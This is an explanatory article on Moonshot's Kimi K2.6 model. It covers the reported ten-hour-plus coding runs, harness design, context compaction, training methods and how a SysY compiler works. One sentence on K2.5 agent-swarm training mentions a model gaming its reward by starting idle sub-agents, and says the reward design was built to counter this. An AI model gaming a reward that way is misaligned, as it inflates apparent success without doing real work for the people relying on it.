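# Kimi K2.6's long autonomous coding runs and its SysY compiler

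## Kimi K2.6 and the three coding runs Moonshot reported

Kimi K2.6 is a large language model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 20 April 2026. Moonshot presented it as a model for programming work that runs for hours without human intervention, and described three such jobs as evidence, each lasting ten hours or more. In one, the model wrote a compiler (a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can execute) for SysY, a small language that Chinese universities use in compiler courses. In another, it wrote software in the programming language Zig to run a small language model on a Mac, then made that software faster. In the third, it reworked exchange-core, an open-source engine that matches buy and sell orders on a financial market. All three accounts come from Moonshot. The company published the Zig and exchange-core results itself, while the compiler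 result became public through the press.

### The company and the model

The Wire China's *Who is Moonshot AI* (2025) described Moonshot, a Beijing firm, as the newest peer of Alibaba and DeepSeek at the top of China's AI industry. Moonshot owed that standing to the summer 2025 release of K2, the model behind its Kimi chatbot. K2.6 descends from K2 through K2.5 and is no longer Moonshot's newest model. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving AI-written code, lists K2.7 Code and K3 after it.

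Sources give slightly different launch dates for Kimi K2.6. Yicai Global's *China's Moonshot AI Releases Kimi K2.6, Pushing Boundaries in Coding, Multi-Agent Capabilities* gives 21 April, and NVIDIA's *Kimi K2.6* (2026) gives 29 April. But according to Cloudflare's *Moonshot AI Kimi K2.6 now available on Workers AI* (2026), the hosting company was already offering the model to its customers on 20 April, so the earlier date is correct.

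A language model's behaviour depends on its parameters, or weights, which are numbers that training adjusts. K2.6 is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its weights and run it on their own machines. "Open-weight" seems more accurate than Moonshot's term, "open source", because Moonshot has not disclosed the full make-up of the training data, as the data-labelling company Kili Technology pointed out.

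The licence is a modified version of the MIT licence, which lets people use, change and sell software as long as they keep the copyright notice. Moonshot added one condition. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight Kimi K2.6 takes on GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6*, a company must visibly credit "Kimi K2.6" in any commercial product that has more than 100 million monthly users or brings in over $20 million a month. The programmer Simon Willison, in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, traces this clause to the K2 licence of July 2025.

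K2.6 has about 1 trillion parameters, but its mixture-of-experts design uses only 32 billion of them for each token, a unit of text that is often part of a word. Hugging Face's *Kimi K2.6*, a copy of the specification sheet that Moonshot supplies with the download, gives the details. Each token passes through 61 layers. In an ordinary model, every layer has one large block of parameters that processes every token. In 60 of K2.6's layers, 384 smaller blocks, called experts, replace that block. A small routing component scores the experts for each token, and the eight with the highest scores process it, together with one shared expert that processes every token. The layer combines their outputs and passes the result to the next layer, where experts are selected again.

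The dimensions on the specification sheet are enough for a rough check of both headline numbers. Inside the model a token is a list of 7,168 numbers, and each expert has an inner width of 2,048. An expert of the type K2.6 uses consists of three tables of 7,168 × 2,048 weights, or about 44 million parameters. It follows that:

- all experts: 384 × 60 × 44 million ≈ 1.01 trillion parameters
- experts active for one token: 9 × 60 × 44 million ≈ 24 billion parameters

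The other roughly 8 billion active parameters are mostly in the attention components, which relate tokens to one another, and in the one layer without experts. The model selects eight experts anew for each token, though SiliconANGLE's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi-K2.6 model with 1T parameters, attention optimizations* (2026) says it selects them per prompt. A run of many hours probably uses nearly all the experts at some point.

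This design saves computation but does little to reduce storage. All trillion parameters must be available when K2.6 runs, and although Moonshot compresses most of them to four bits each, they still take up roughly half a terabyte, which in practice requires a server. The basic design is older than K2.6. *Kimi K2*, the technical report by Moonshot's Kimi Team on the 2025 model, gives the same figures of 1 trillion total parameters and 32 billion active ones.

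K2.6's context window, the most text the model can take into account at once, is 262,144 tokens (256 × 1,024, hence the "256K" on the specification sheet). During a long job, the instructions, the model's earlier output and everything it has read share that space.

### Agents, tool calls and runs

A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when it runs in a loop, choosing an action, receiving the result and continuing from there. The harness is the program that runs this loop. It executes the actions, returns the results and manages the model's input. A tool call is one action that the model requests, such as running a command or editing a file.

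Suppose a hotel's booking program fails a test because it counts a stay from 1 May to 4 May as two nights instead of three. A developer asks the agent for a fix, and the harness passes this request to the model along with a list of the tools it may use. The model's first tool call is a request to run the tests. The harness runs them and returns the output, which shows the failure. With its second call, the model opens the file that contains the calculation and finds that the code subtracts one night too many. The third call corrects the line, and the fourth runs the tests again. They pass, so the model writes a short closing message with no tool call, which ends the loop.

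That was a run, which is one continuous session of an agent working on one task, and it took four tool calls. A long-horizon task needs hundreds or thousands of steps that depend on one another. The loop is the same, but far more can go wrong. An early mistake can stay hidden until much of the later work depends on it, and by then the agent may no longer have the original decision in its context.

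Moonshot AI gave the model six simple tools for one well-known family of coding benchmarks, according to the notes to its launch post, *Kimi K2.6*. They run shell commands, create a file, insert text, display a file, replace a passage and submit the finished work. In the post, Moonshot does not name the harness it used for the long runs. On the specification sheet, it recommends its own harness, Kimi Code CLI, to users, but that doesn't establish that its engineers used it for those runs.

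Moonshot had been training its models for this kind of work since K2. In the final stages of K2's training, it used many synthetic examples of agents at work, as well as reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in which the model acted in real and simulated environments.

### What Moonshot reported

The table below gives the figures for each run. The Zig and exchange-core figures come from the launch post, and the compiler figures are from *Kimi K2.6 runs agents for days*, an article by the technology news site VentureBeat. The functional tests in the compiler row each compile a program, run it and compare its output with the expected output. Throughput is work completed per second.

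| Task | Duration | Tool calls | Iterations | Reported result | Place of publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build a SysY compiler from scratch | 10 hours | No figure found | No figure found | All 140 functional tests passed | VentureBeat, citing a document from Moonshot |
| Write and speed up a language-model inference engine in Zig | Over 12 hours | Over 4,000 | 14 | Throughput up from about 15 to about 193 tokens per second | Moonshot's launch post |
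| Speed up the trading engine exchange-core | 13 hours | Over 1,000 | 12 optimisation strategies | Over 4,000 lines modified; "medium" throughput up from 0.43 to 1.24 million transactions per second, "performance" throughput from 1.23 to 2.86 million | Moonshot's launch post |

The columns are only loosely comparable. Moonshot does not define "iteration", but it presumably means a full cycle of changing the program and measuring its speed. It can't mean one turn of the loop, because the Zig run's 4,000 calls over 14 iterations work out at nearly 300 per iteration. The 12 strategies in the exchange-core run averaged about 80 calls each. If the stated minimums are close to the real totals, the agent made a tool call about every 11 seconds in the Zig run and about every 47 seconds in the exchange-core run. The number of calls is therefore a poor guide to how much an agent got done, and the missing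 count for the compiler matters less than it may seem.

The agent almost certainly could not keep the whole history of the Zig run in its context window. The window holds 262,144 tokens, or about 65 for each of the run's 4,000 tool calls. A few lines of program output would use up those 65 tokens, which also have to cover the model's reasoning and its request.

The figure 4,000 appears in the launch post as the number of tool calls in the Zig run, the number of modified lines in exchange-core, and the number of steps in a separate feature for running many agents at once. The Decoder reported that the model made more than 4,000 calls over twelve hours "in languages like Rust, Go, and Python", but the run with 4,000 calls was in Zig. Moonshot's post names those three languages as examples of the model's range.

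Besides the three coding runs, Moonshot reported that its infrastructure team had used a K2.6 agent for five days to monitor systems and respond to incidents. It also reported that the model can split a job among a "swarm" of up to 300 sub-agents working in parallel.

### Where the claims come from

Moonshot described the Zig and exchange-core runs in its launch post, which includes the figures in the table, so anyone can read exactly what it claimed. These are still a company's claims about its own product, made on the day of its release.

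The launch post, the specification sheet and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.6* product page do not mention the compiler. The claim appears in a single sentence of VentureBeat's article, which attributes it to a "separate technical document" that Moonshot had provided to the site. Moonshot claimed that K2.6 built a full SysY compiler from scratch in 10 hours and passed all 140 functional tests without human intervention. It also estimated that the work was equivalent to that of four engineers over two months. The same article then describes the exchange-core run with a quotation that matches the launch post almost word for word, so a reader could easily assume that both accounts came from the same publication.

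ZDNET, another technology news site, apparently reported the compiler claim too. According to the aggregator Claw Times, ZDNET gave the same 10 hours, 140 tests and comparison with four engineers. This adds little weight, because the comparison is Moonshot's own and both news sites are repeating the company's figures.

Moonshot does not seem to have published the document. NVIDIA's page for the model has a link labelled "Kimi K2.6 Technical Report", but it opens the paper on the previous model, which *π-Bench* (2026), a study of personal-assistant agents, cites as *Kimi k2.5: Visual agentic intelligence*. Kili Technology, writing after the launch, treated the specification sheet as the primary source on K2.6 because there was no technical report. None appeared among Moonshot's later research posts either. The menu on Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*, from July 2026, has entries for K2.6,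 K2.5, agent swarms and several other subjects, but none for the compiler. A copy may exist somewhere less visible, such as a code repository.

This matters more for the compiler than for the other two runs. Exchange-core and Qwen3.5-0.8B, the small language model in the Zig run, are both public, and K2.6's weights are open. An outsider with a suitable server could therefore attempt something close to either of those runs and compare speeds, even without Moonshot's exact instructions. Repeating the compiler run would first require knowing which 140 tests Moonshot used, what the agent was given at the start, and which processor the compiler targeted, none of which VentureBeat's sentence specifies.

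## How a coding agent keeps working for ten hours or more

The agent loop itself doesn't limit how long a run can last. Runs of thousands of calls are hard because the history outgrows the context window and mistakes pile up.

### The loop, step by step

A language model retains nothing from one request to the next, so the harness has to resend the whole conversation at every step: a system prompt (standing instructions on how to work), descriptions of the tools, the task, and all the reasoning, tool calls and results so far. Zhang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Marathoner*, a study of how to train agents for very long runs, write a complete run as

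(τ₀, a₀, o₀, τ₁, a₁, o₁, …, τ_T, A)

where each τ is a piece of reasoning, each a is an action, each o is the observation that comes back, and A is the final answer.

Because the model decides when to give its final answer, it may stop too early, or it may repeat a failing command and never finish. Harnesses therefore add stopping rules. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a harness they built from scratch that ends every run after at most 300 steps. It inserts a reminder to try something else after five identical tool calls in a row, and ends the run after eight identical failing calls. A run like Moonshot's Zig job, with over 4,000 calls, would need a far higher step limit.

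The same harness has features that keep small failures from growing. When a command fails, the model receives the error message as an ordinary observation, so the failure uses up only one step and the run continues. After each edit to a Python file, a fast checker looks for syntax errors and undefined names, and the harness includes the findings in the result of the edit. The harness also blocks edits to any file that the model hasn't read during the session.

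A permission layer sorts every action into "allow", "ask" or "deny". An "ask" would leave an overnight run idle until someone approved the action, so whoever starts an unattended run has to settle these permissions beforehand. Moonshot AI's launch post does not include the settings for the Zig and exchange-core runs.

### Why the history does not fit

K2.6's context window would allow only about 65 tokens per call in the Zig run, and real steps use far more. In *CliffCompaction*, Nguyen, Cho and colleagues (2026) had K2.6 speed up programs for graphics processors, with a limit of 200 steps and no compaction. The window filled up before step 200 in 76% of the runs, at a median of 122 steps, or roughly 2,100 tokens per step. The training examples that *daVinci-Agency* (2026) built from long programming jobs average 85,000 tokens and 116 tool calls, or about 730 tokens per call.

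At those rates, 4,000 calls would produce between 3 and 9 million tokens, enough to fill K2.6's window 11 to 33 times. The upper figure may be too high, since a model can request several calls in one step. Either way, most of the run's history has to leave the window. This would still be true with a larger window. K2.6's successor has a window of one million tokens, according to *Kimi K3* (2026), which leaves only 250 tokens for each of the 4,000 calls.

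Long histories also require a lot of processing. The harness resends the conversation at every step, so the total text the model processes grows with roughly the square of the number of steps. If each step adds 2,100 tokens, the model has processed about 16 million tokens by step 122, although the conversation is only about a quarter of a million tokens long.

Providers reduce this cost by caching the intermediate results for text the model has already processed. In the models that Nguyen and colleagues studied, an uncached token costs five to six times as much as a cached one. But the cache is valid only up to the first change in the conversation. If the harness deletes something near the beginning, the model has to process everything after it again. A harness that trims a little at every step can therefore cost more than one that never trims.

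### Ways to shorten the history

In its benchmark notes, Moonshot describes several ways of handling a full context window. For Humanity's Last Exam (a set of expert-level questions, run with tools allowed) and the web-search test WideSearch, the harness kept only the latest round of tool messages once the conversation passed a threshold. For BrowseComp, another web-research test, it used "discard-all", which deletes the accumulated history so that the model restarts with little more than the question. For DeepSearchQA, the harness did nothing when the window filled, and Moonshot counted every task that exceeded it as a failure.

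Throwing everything away can work well. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the Kimi Team's technical report on the previous model, gives a BrowseComp score of 60.6% without any such technique and 74.9% with discard-all. A search that runs out of room would fail anyway, so starting over can only help.

A harness can also replace the older part of the conversation with a summary written by a model. Moonshot does not mention this method in its notes, but it was probably available in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. Moonshot ran that test with the standard harness, Terminus-2, which has built-in summarisation, as Nguyen and colleagues point out. For its tests on SWE-bench, in which agents fix real problems from open-source projects, Moonshot does not name any method.

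None of this establishes what the harness did during the three long runs. Most of the documented methods come from question-answering tests, where the agent leaves only an answer, whereas an agent in a coding run saves its work to disk.

Moonshot also says that it ran its Terminal-Bench test in "preserve thinking" mode, but doesn't explain the term. The name suggests that the harness sends the model's earlier reasoning back to it at later steps, while other setups remove it to save space. If so, the model could see why it made a decision as well as what it did. The reasoning may take up only a modest amount of extra space. Nguyen and colleagues found that in another model's Terminal-Bench conversations, those of GLM 5.1, tool results made up 56% of the tokens and tool calls 28%. The remaining 16% included both reasoning and instructions.

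### Files as memory

Anything the agent writes to disk survives compaction. The most important record is the program itself, because the agent can reread code that is no longer in its context. Tests record what the program should do, and a version-control system such as Git keeps earlier states of the code with a short message on each change.

The code does not show what the agent tried and rejected. Suppose that at call 900 an agent finds that a new memory layout makes its program slower, so it restores the old one. By call 2,000 that episode has left the context window, and the agent may try the same layout again. A line in a notes file ("tried packed layout, 8% slower, reverted") would keep the agent from repeating the test, as long as the harness or the instructions make it read the file after each compaction.

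Fan and colleagues tested two kinds of external memory. The first was a plan that the model could update through a tool. The harness reinserted the plan at every step, so compaction could not remove it. The second was an archive of deleted tool results that the model could retrieve.

The models rarely used the archive. In 36 of the 64 experimental settings that offered it, they never used it. Adding the archive to plain deletion raised the success rate in 15 comparisons, lowered it in 14 and made no difference in three. A likely reason is that an agent can usually rerun the command or reopen the file, which also gives it an up-to-date result.

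Sub-agents are another way to save context space. In K2.5's "agent swarm", a main agent hands parts of a job to other agents, each with its own context window, and gets back only the relevant results. K2.5 scored 78.4% on BrowseComp with the swarm, somewhat higher than with discard-all. The launch post does not mention sub-agents in its accounts of the Zig and exchange-core runs.

### Evidence on compaction

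The best evidence on how compaction affects K2.6 itself comes from *CliffCompaction*, a paper about a method of the same name. When the conversation reaches a set size, the method rebuilds it by fixed rules. It keeps the system prompt, the task and the most recent turns whole. In the older material, it deletes every tool result longer than 500 characters, cuts each piece of reasoning to 300 characters, and reduces each tool call to a signature, such as the command and the file name. The signature is enough for the model to repeat the call if it needs the result again.

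When the conversation fills up a second time, a typical summariser condenses the block from the first compaction together with everything that has happened since, so the new summary contains a summary of a summary. CliffCompaction deletes the earlier block and condenses only what came after it. This loses more information, but it never condenses the same material twice.

Nguyen and colleagues prefer this because repeated summarising compounds small omissions and distortions, and because a model can mistake a mostly correct summary for a complete one and not go back to the original files.

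One experiment compared CliffCompaction with Terminus-2's own summariser, using K2.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Without any compaction, K2.6 solved 59.2% of the tasks at an average cost of $0.40 each.

| Context limit | Summarisation: tasks solved | Cost per task | CliffCompaction: tasks solved | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 tokens | 58.4% | $0.24 | 61.4% | $0.24 |
| 16,000 tokens | 55.5% | $0.26 | 61.4% | $0.19 |
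| 8,000 tokens | 43.0% | $0.60 | 50.0% | $0.25 |

The advantage of about two percentage points over the full window is within the variation between repeated runs. But K2.6 did as well with a sixteenth of its usual window, at about half the cost. At 8,000 tokens both methods do much worse, and summarisation becomes more expensive than no compaction, presumably because the harness has to keep calling the summariser.

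Most Terminal-Bench tasks are short. KernelBench Level 3, the graphics-processor benchmark on which K2.6 filled its context window after a median of 122 steps, is closer to Moonshot's speed-up runs. It has 50 problems, and the score is the geometric mean of the speed-ups over a standard implementation, with a heavy penalty for unsolved problems. Without compaction, K2.6 reached 1.51 times the baseline speed. Compaction at 128,000 tokens let it keep working and finding improvements, and it reached 1.87 times the baseline after 200 steps and 2.48 times after 400.

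The case against summaries looks weaker on these longer jobs. In a 400-step comparison on the same benchmark with the later model K2.7, CliffCompaction reached 3.58 times the baseline speed and summarisation reached 3.47 times, both for about $8 per problem. If errors built up quickly through chains of summaries, the gap should have been wider. A "sliding window", which keeps dropping the oldest turns and so keeps invalidating the cache, reached only 2.86 times the baseline speed and cost $21.52 per problem. These sessions had only a tenth as many steps as the Zig run had tool calls, so accumulated errors could still matter in a run that long.

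Fan and colleagues reached a similar view from a much broader set of experiments, though none used a Kimi model. They tested Mistral-Medium-3.5 and three sizes of Nemotron-3 on SWE-bench Verified (500 tasks) and Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89 tasks). For each combination of model and benchmark, they tried five context strategies at four window sizes, plus one setting without the plan and one with a command line as the only tool. That makes 22 settings for each of the eight combinations, or 176 in all.

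The strategies for managing the context window were to do nothing, delete old tool results, delete them but keep an archive, summarise the conversation, or combine these in stages. The staged strategy deletes old results when the window is 60% full and summarises only if the conversation still fills 85% of it.

With a window of 32,000 tokens, compaction raised the success rate on SWE-bench by an average of 35.7 percentage points. At 128,000 tokens the gain was only 2.7 points, because just 8.7% of the runs without compaction overflowed the window and failed, compared with 78.7% in the smaller one. No run with compaction overflowed at any window size. The four compaction strategies had similar success rates, although the staged one was cheapest for seven of the eight combinations.

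The gain shrinks with larger windows only because most of these tasks fit into 128,000 tokens. A run of 4,000 calls would overflow even K2.6's window many times, so it resembles the 32,000-token case, where whether a run can continue depends on compaction.

The effects of other harness features depended heavily on the model. The plan raised the smallest model's success rate on SWE-bench by 11.6 points. For the two strongest models, it slightly lowered success but cut costs by about 30%, mostly by removing repeated checks after an edit. Taking away every tool except the command line lowered the smallest model's success rate by 15 points, but it raised the largest Nemotron's by 3.6 points and halved its cost. It is hard to guess from these results which harness would suit K2.6. A figure such as "4,000 tool calls" also partly reflects the tools on offer, because a model that can combine several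 commands in one call needs fewer calls for the same work.

### The arithmetic of errors

Compaction keeps a run alive, but it doesn't keep it on course. Suppose that each step goes right with probability p, that steps are independent, and that a single mistake ruins the job. A run of n steps then succeeds with probability pⁿ. For an even chance over 4,000 steps,

p = 0.5^(1/4,000) ≈ 0.99983

so the agent would need 99.983% reliability per step, or about one mistake in 5,800 steps. At 99.9% the chance of finishing falls to 1.8%. At 99% it is practically zero, even though the same 99% gives a 31% chance over 116 steps, the average number of tool calls in a *daVinci-Agency* example.

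No one should expect that kind of reliability from a language model, and long runs don't require it, because most mistakes in programming can be undone. Let q be the share of its mistakes that the agent notices and repairs. The chance of a lasting mistake at each step is then (1 − p)(1 − q), and the run succeeds with probability

[1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)]ⁿ

Over a long run, noticing mistakes matters far more than never making any. If each step has a 99% chance of being right (p), the agent must repair about 98.3% of its mistakes (q) to have an even chance of finishing 4,000 steps. It makes around 40 mistakes and leaves 0.7 unrepaired on average. If every repair takes ten steps, the run becomes about 10% longer.

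Programming suits long autonomous runs unusually well because tests expose hidden mistakes, often within a step or two, and version control can restore the last working version. In optimisation work, the agent can also measure speed after every change and keep the change only if the tests still pass and the program is faster. The saved version then never gets worse on the things the agent measures. The 14 iterations of the Zig run and the 12 strategies of the exchange-core run would fit this pattern, although Moonshot does not say how many changes the agent discarded.

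The weak point in the calculation is its assumption of independence. A model that misunderstands a rule of a programming language will probably make the same mistake everywhere. If it also writes the tests, they may contain the same misunderstanding, and q drops to nearly zero for the mistakes that matter most. Tests from someone else help, but only with the behaviour they cover. The calculation is also too pessimistic in one respect, because many mistakes are harmless. Opening the wrong file, for example, wastes only one step. The formulas show why checking matters, but they can't predict how often K2.6 would finish a 4,000-step job.

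### Training a model for long runs

A harness can supply tests and error messages, but the model has to use them well. Moonshot's technical reports on K2 and K2.5 describe how it trained its models to do this.

To train K2, Moonshot first produced examples of successful tool use. According to *Kimi K2*, the company gathered more than 3,000 real tools from GitHub and generated over 20,000 synthetic ones, then created thousands of agents with different instructions and sets of tools. Each task came with written criteria for success. A language model simulated the user, while a separate simulator stood in for the tools, tracked earlier actions and sometimes returned partial failures. Another model evaluated the results, and only successful attempts went into the training data. Because simulated tools can behave unrealistically, Moonshot added real programming environments that ran the code and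 tested it.

The next stage was reinforcement learning. For software work, Moonshot collected problem reports and proposed code changes from GitHub and paired them with automated tests. The training system could run more than 10,000 isolated environments at once. It could also pause an unfinished attempt and continue it in the next round of training, so that long attempts didn't hold up the others.

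The learning rule compares several attempts at the same problem. Suppose the model tries to fix a bug eight times and two attempts pass the tests. With a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing, the average is 0.25. Training then makes the choices in the two successful attempts more likely, with a weight of 0.75 (1 − 0.25), and those in the six failures less likely, with a weight of 0.25. This method needs a reliable check but no example of a correct solution. Because the reward arrives only at the end, it gives little information about which of several hundred steps caused a failure.

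*Kimi K2.5* extends this approach. Fixed rules set the reward for tasks with checkable answers, including agent tasks, and other models grade qualities that rules cannot capture, such as how closely a response follows its instructions. *Kimi K2.5* also changes the learning rule to ignore tokens on which the current model has moved too far from the version that produced the attempt. The Kimi Team found this essential for stable training on long tasks with many tool calls.

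Another addition, called Toggle, deals with the length of the model's output. Earlier training penalised long answers, and models trained that way tended to cut their reasoning short even on hard problems where more would have helped. Toggle alternates between two phases. In one, the model must stay within a token budget, but only on problems it already solves often enough. In the other, it may use as many tokens as the system permits. In a test on the model K2 Thinking, this reduced output by 25–30% with almost no loss in performance. Shorter reasoning also leaves room for more steps in the context window, though the report gives no measurement of that effect.

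K2.5 also learned to direct sub-agents. Its reward for this had three parts: one for the quality of the final result, one for creating sub-agents at all, and one for sub-agents that finish their assignments. The second part countered the model's tendency to do everything itself, and the third kept it from collecting reward by starting many sub-agents with nothing useful to do. Moonshot gradually reduced both of these to zero, leaving only the reward for the final result. During this stage, Moonshot trained only the main agent and kept the sub-agents fixed, because a good or bad final result doesn't show which sub-agent was responsible.

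No comparable account exists for K2.6. The launch post reports what the model did and how Moonshot tested it, but not how Moonshot trained it. It is therefore unclear how long the longest training tasks were, whether the model practised with compaction, or whether its training included jobs like the three in Moonshot's showcase. K2.6 probably inherited most of the K2 and K2.5 methods, since it has the same basic design and followed K2.5 by less than three months.

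Researchers elsewhere have published methods for this kind of training. *daVinci-Agency* starts from chains of up to five related pull requests (proposed changes to a shared code base), in which later ones extend or repair earlier ones. The agent works through them in order, and its own code, including any mistakes, carries over from each stage to the next. Further training of the model GLM-4.6 on just 239 such examples raised its score on Toolathlon, a test of long tasks with many tools, by 47% in relative terms.

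Zhang and colleagues worked on a larger scale, with 100,000 tasks from 10,000 code repositories. Half the tasks required more than 1,000 lines of new code. To pass, an agent had to satisfy new tests for the added feature without breaking the existing ones. The researchers also joined sets of five tasks into longer jobs. They trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, on 40,820 successful runs by Kimi K3, then used reinforcement learning to train it further. They gave an extra reward to runs in which a judging model identified a valuable action in the second half, such as fixing a hidden bug.

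The resulting agent, Marathoner, averaged 3.56 hours and 648 tool calls per task on FrontierSWE, a set of 17 very hard engineering problems, with reported runs of over ten hours on the most difficult tasks. Training raised its FrontierSWE score from 10.2 to 26.4. A version trained without the joined tasks, the late reward or the variety of harnesses already reached 22.7, so most of the gain came from ordinary training methods. Long runs do not guarantee success, though. On SWE-Marathon, a set of 20 very long programming tasks, Marathoner scored 8.2%, compared with 35.9% for Kimi K3.

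## The SysY language and how a compiler for it works

SysY is a language derived from C and meant to be simple enough for students to write a compiler for. Student teams build SysY compilers in a Chinese national contest, and universities such as Peking University and the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) assign the same task in their courses.

### The language

*SysY 语言定义(2022 版)* (2022), the 2022 edition of the SysY language definition, defines the language for the contest. A program is a single file with exactly one `main` function, and it can also contain other functions, variables and constants. Numbers are either 32-bit signed integers (`int`) or 32-bit floating-point numbers (`float`). The 2020 edition did not have `float`. Arrays of either type can have several dimensions. The compiler converts between the two types automatically where a program mixes them, and programmers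 cannot request a conversion explicitly.

Functions can take numbers and arrays, and return an `int`, a `float` or nothing. A function gets its own copy of each number but only the address of each array, so changing an array element also changes the caller's array. The control-flow statements are `if`, `while`, `break`, `continue` and `return`.

SysY has no statements for input or output. Programs instead call functions in a runtime library that comes with the language. Some of these functions take a text string, which is not a SysY type, so the compiler must handle those calls specially.

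Standard SysY has only 31 grammar rules and leaves out much of C, including `for`, `switch` and shorthand such as `i++`. It also lacks structures, enumerations, pointers, characters, type casts, bit operations and compound assignments such as `x += 2`. *MimiC*, a compiler by the USTB NSCSCC team of students in Beijing, accepts an extended SysY that has all seven. The standard language has no way to declare a function before defining it, and a name is valid only from its definition onwards, so two functions cannot call each other.

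The work involved in writing a SysY compiler can vary somewhat between courses, because they adapt the language and target different processors. csdiy.wiki's *PKU Compiler Principles Practice*, a guide to Peking University's project, lists control flow, function calls and arrays among the features that students implement, but not floating-point numbers. Those students generate code for RISC-V, an open processor design, while NUDT-compiler's *AGENTS.md* describes a six-lab course that targets 64-bit ARM chips.

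### One program from source to assembly

The program below computes the cost of an order for three items. It multiplies each item's quantity by the price plus tax, which is the same for every item, and adds up the results.

```c
int cost(int q[], int price, int tax) {
  int i = 0, sum = 0;
  while (i < 3) {
    sum = sum + q[i] * (price + tax);
    i = i + 1;
  }
  return sum;
}
int main() {
  int q[3] = {2, 0, 5};
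  return cost(q, 10, 1);
}
```

The correct result is 77, or seven items at 11 each. A compiler works in stages to produce it. Peking University's *《编译原理（实验班）》课程简介* (2025), the opening lecture of an advanced compiler course, demonstrates these stages on a single assignment statement.

The first stage, lexical analysis, splits the text into tokens. These are different from a language model's tokens: in a compiler, a token is a name, number, keyword or symbol of the programming language. The fourth line of the program becomes 15 tokens, with `ID` marking a name:

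```
ID(sum)  =  ID(sum)  +  ID(q)  [  ID(i)  ]  *
(  ID(price)  +  ID(tax)  )  ;
```

Next, the parser uses the grammar to work out how the tokens belong together. It produces a syntax tree, in which each operation sits above the things it operates on:

```
assign
├─ sum
└─ add
   ├─ sum
   └─ multiply
      ├─ element
      │  ├─ q
      │  └─ i
      └─ add
         ├─ price
         └─ tax
```

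The tree has no parentheses because its shape already puts `price + tax` before the multiplication. The grammar determines the rest of the order. One rule builds sums out of products, and another builds products out of single items, so multiplication always ends up lower in the tree than an addition outside parentheses.

A program can satisfy the grammar and still make no sense. The line `sum[i] = cost(q);` parses without trouble, but `sum` is not an array and `cost` needs three arguments. Semantic analysis finds such errors with the help of a symbol table, which records what each name refers to:

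| Name | Where it is valid | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| `cost` | From its definition to the end of the file | Function that takes an `int` array and two `int` values and returns an `int` |
| `q`, `price`, `tax` | Inside `cost` | Parameters: the address of an array and two `int` values |
| `i`, `sum` | Inside `cost` | `int` variables |
| `main` | From its definition to the end of the file | Function that takes nothing and returns an `int` |
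| `q` | Inside `main` | Array of three `int` values |

The compiler then translates the tree into an intermediate representation (IR), a form between source code and machine instructions. The version below uses Koopa IR. *Koopa*, pku-minic's software library for this IR, describes it as an IR for teaching compilers at Peking University. Names begin with `@` or `%`, and `i32` means a 32-bit integer.

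```
fun @cost(@q: *i32, @price: i32, @tax: i32): i32 {
%entry:
  jump %test(0, 0)
%test(%i: i32, %sum: i32):
  %more = lt %i, 3
  br %more, %body, %end
%body:
  %p = getptr @q, %i
  %n = load %p
  %unit = add @price, @tax
  %part = mul %n, %unit
  %sum2 = add %sum, %part
  %i2 = add %i, 1
  jump %test(%i2, %sum2)
%end:
  ret %sum
}
```

Each line now performs one small operation. The loop has become labelled blocks with jumps between them. `%test` compares `i` with 3, and `br` jumps to `%body` if `i` is smaller and to `%end` if not. In `%body`, `getptr` finds the address of `q[i]` and `load` fetches the number stored there.

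The program's single variable `sum` appears here as both `%sum` and `%sum2`. Koopa IR uses static single assignment form, in which each name gets its value at only one place in the code. Each round of the loop computes a new total, `%sum2`, which `%body` passes back to `%test` as the next `%sum`. Peking University's *中间表示* (2024), a lecture on IRs, explains that wherever a name is used, the compiler can immediately find the one instruction that produced its value. This makes later optimisation much easier.

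An IR also separates the language from the processor. A team that wants to support ARM as well as RISC-V can keep everything up to the IR and write only a second back end, the part that generates instructions. When the final program runs incorrectly, the IR also helps show where the fault began. *ARMv7a上的SysY编译器*, a SysY compiler for ARM processors, can print both its syntax tree and its IR for this purpose.

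The last stage produces assembly, a readable form of machine instructions. A processor calculates with registers, a few very fast storage locations inside the chip, and keeps everything else in memory. Each function call gets a section of memory, called a stack frame, for its own data, and the register `sp` holds the frame's address.

In the simplest method, every value in the IR has its own place in the stack frame. For each IR instruction, the compiler loads the inputs into registers, calculates and stores the result again. Peking University's *目标代码生成（基础版）* (2025), a lecture on generating code, offers this as the way out for students who don't want to keep track of which register holds what. On a 32-bit RISC-V processor, the lines for `%unit` and `%part` become:

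```
lw   t0, 4(sp)       # load price
lw   t1, 8(sp)       # load tax
add  t0, t0, t1
sw   t0, 32(sp)      # store %unit
lw   t0, 28(sp)      # load %n
lw   t1, 32(sp)      # load %unit
mul  t0, t0, t1
sw   t0, 36(sp)      # store %part
```

The code is correct but slow, because six of these eight instructions only move data. One of the six loads a value that the processor stored two instructions earlier.

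The `main` function is short enough to show in full, with a few unnecessary loads and stores left out:

```
main:
  addi sp, sp, -16     # make a 16-byte stack frame
  sw   ra, 12(sp)      # save the return address
  li   t0, 2
  sw   t0, 0(sp)       # q[0] = 2
  sw   zero, 4(sp)     # q[1] = 0
  li   t0, 5
  sw   t0, 8(sp)       # q[2] = 5
  mv   a0, sp          # first argument: address of q
  li   a1, 10          # second argument
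  li   a2, 1           # third argument
  call cost
  lw   ra, 12(sp)      # restore the return address
  addi sp, sp, 16      # remove the frame
  ret
```

RISC-V programs pass the first arguments of a call in the registers `a0`, `a1`, `a2` and so on, and return a result in `a0`. `cost` leaves 77 in `a0`, so `main` can return it without doing anything more. The SysY definition requires `main`'s return value to appear in the output, so a functional test can check it.

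### Where beginners' compilers go wrong

The example avoids most of the difficult parts of SysY, such as short-circuit evaluation. In the condition `i < 3 && q[i] > 0`, the program must not evaluate the right side if the left side is false. A compiler that treats `&&` like addition produces code that evaluates both sides and then combines them. When `i` reaches 3, that code reads `q[3]`, which doesn't exist. In the stack frame above, the return address is stored there, so the read doesn't crash the program, and the loop still ends when it should because the left side is false. A test would reveal the mistake only if the right side had a visible effect, such as calling a function that prints. The correct translation uses a jump to skip the right side when the left side is false.

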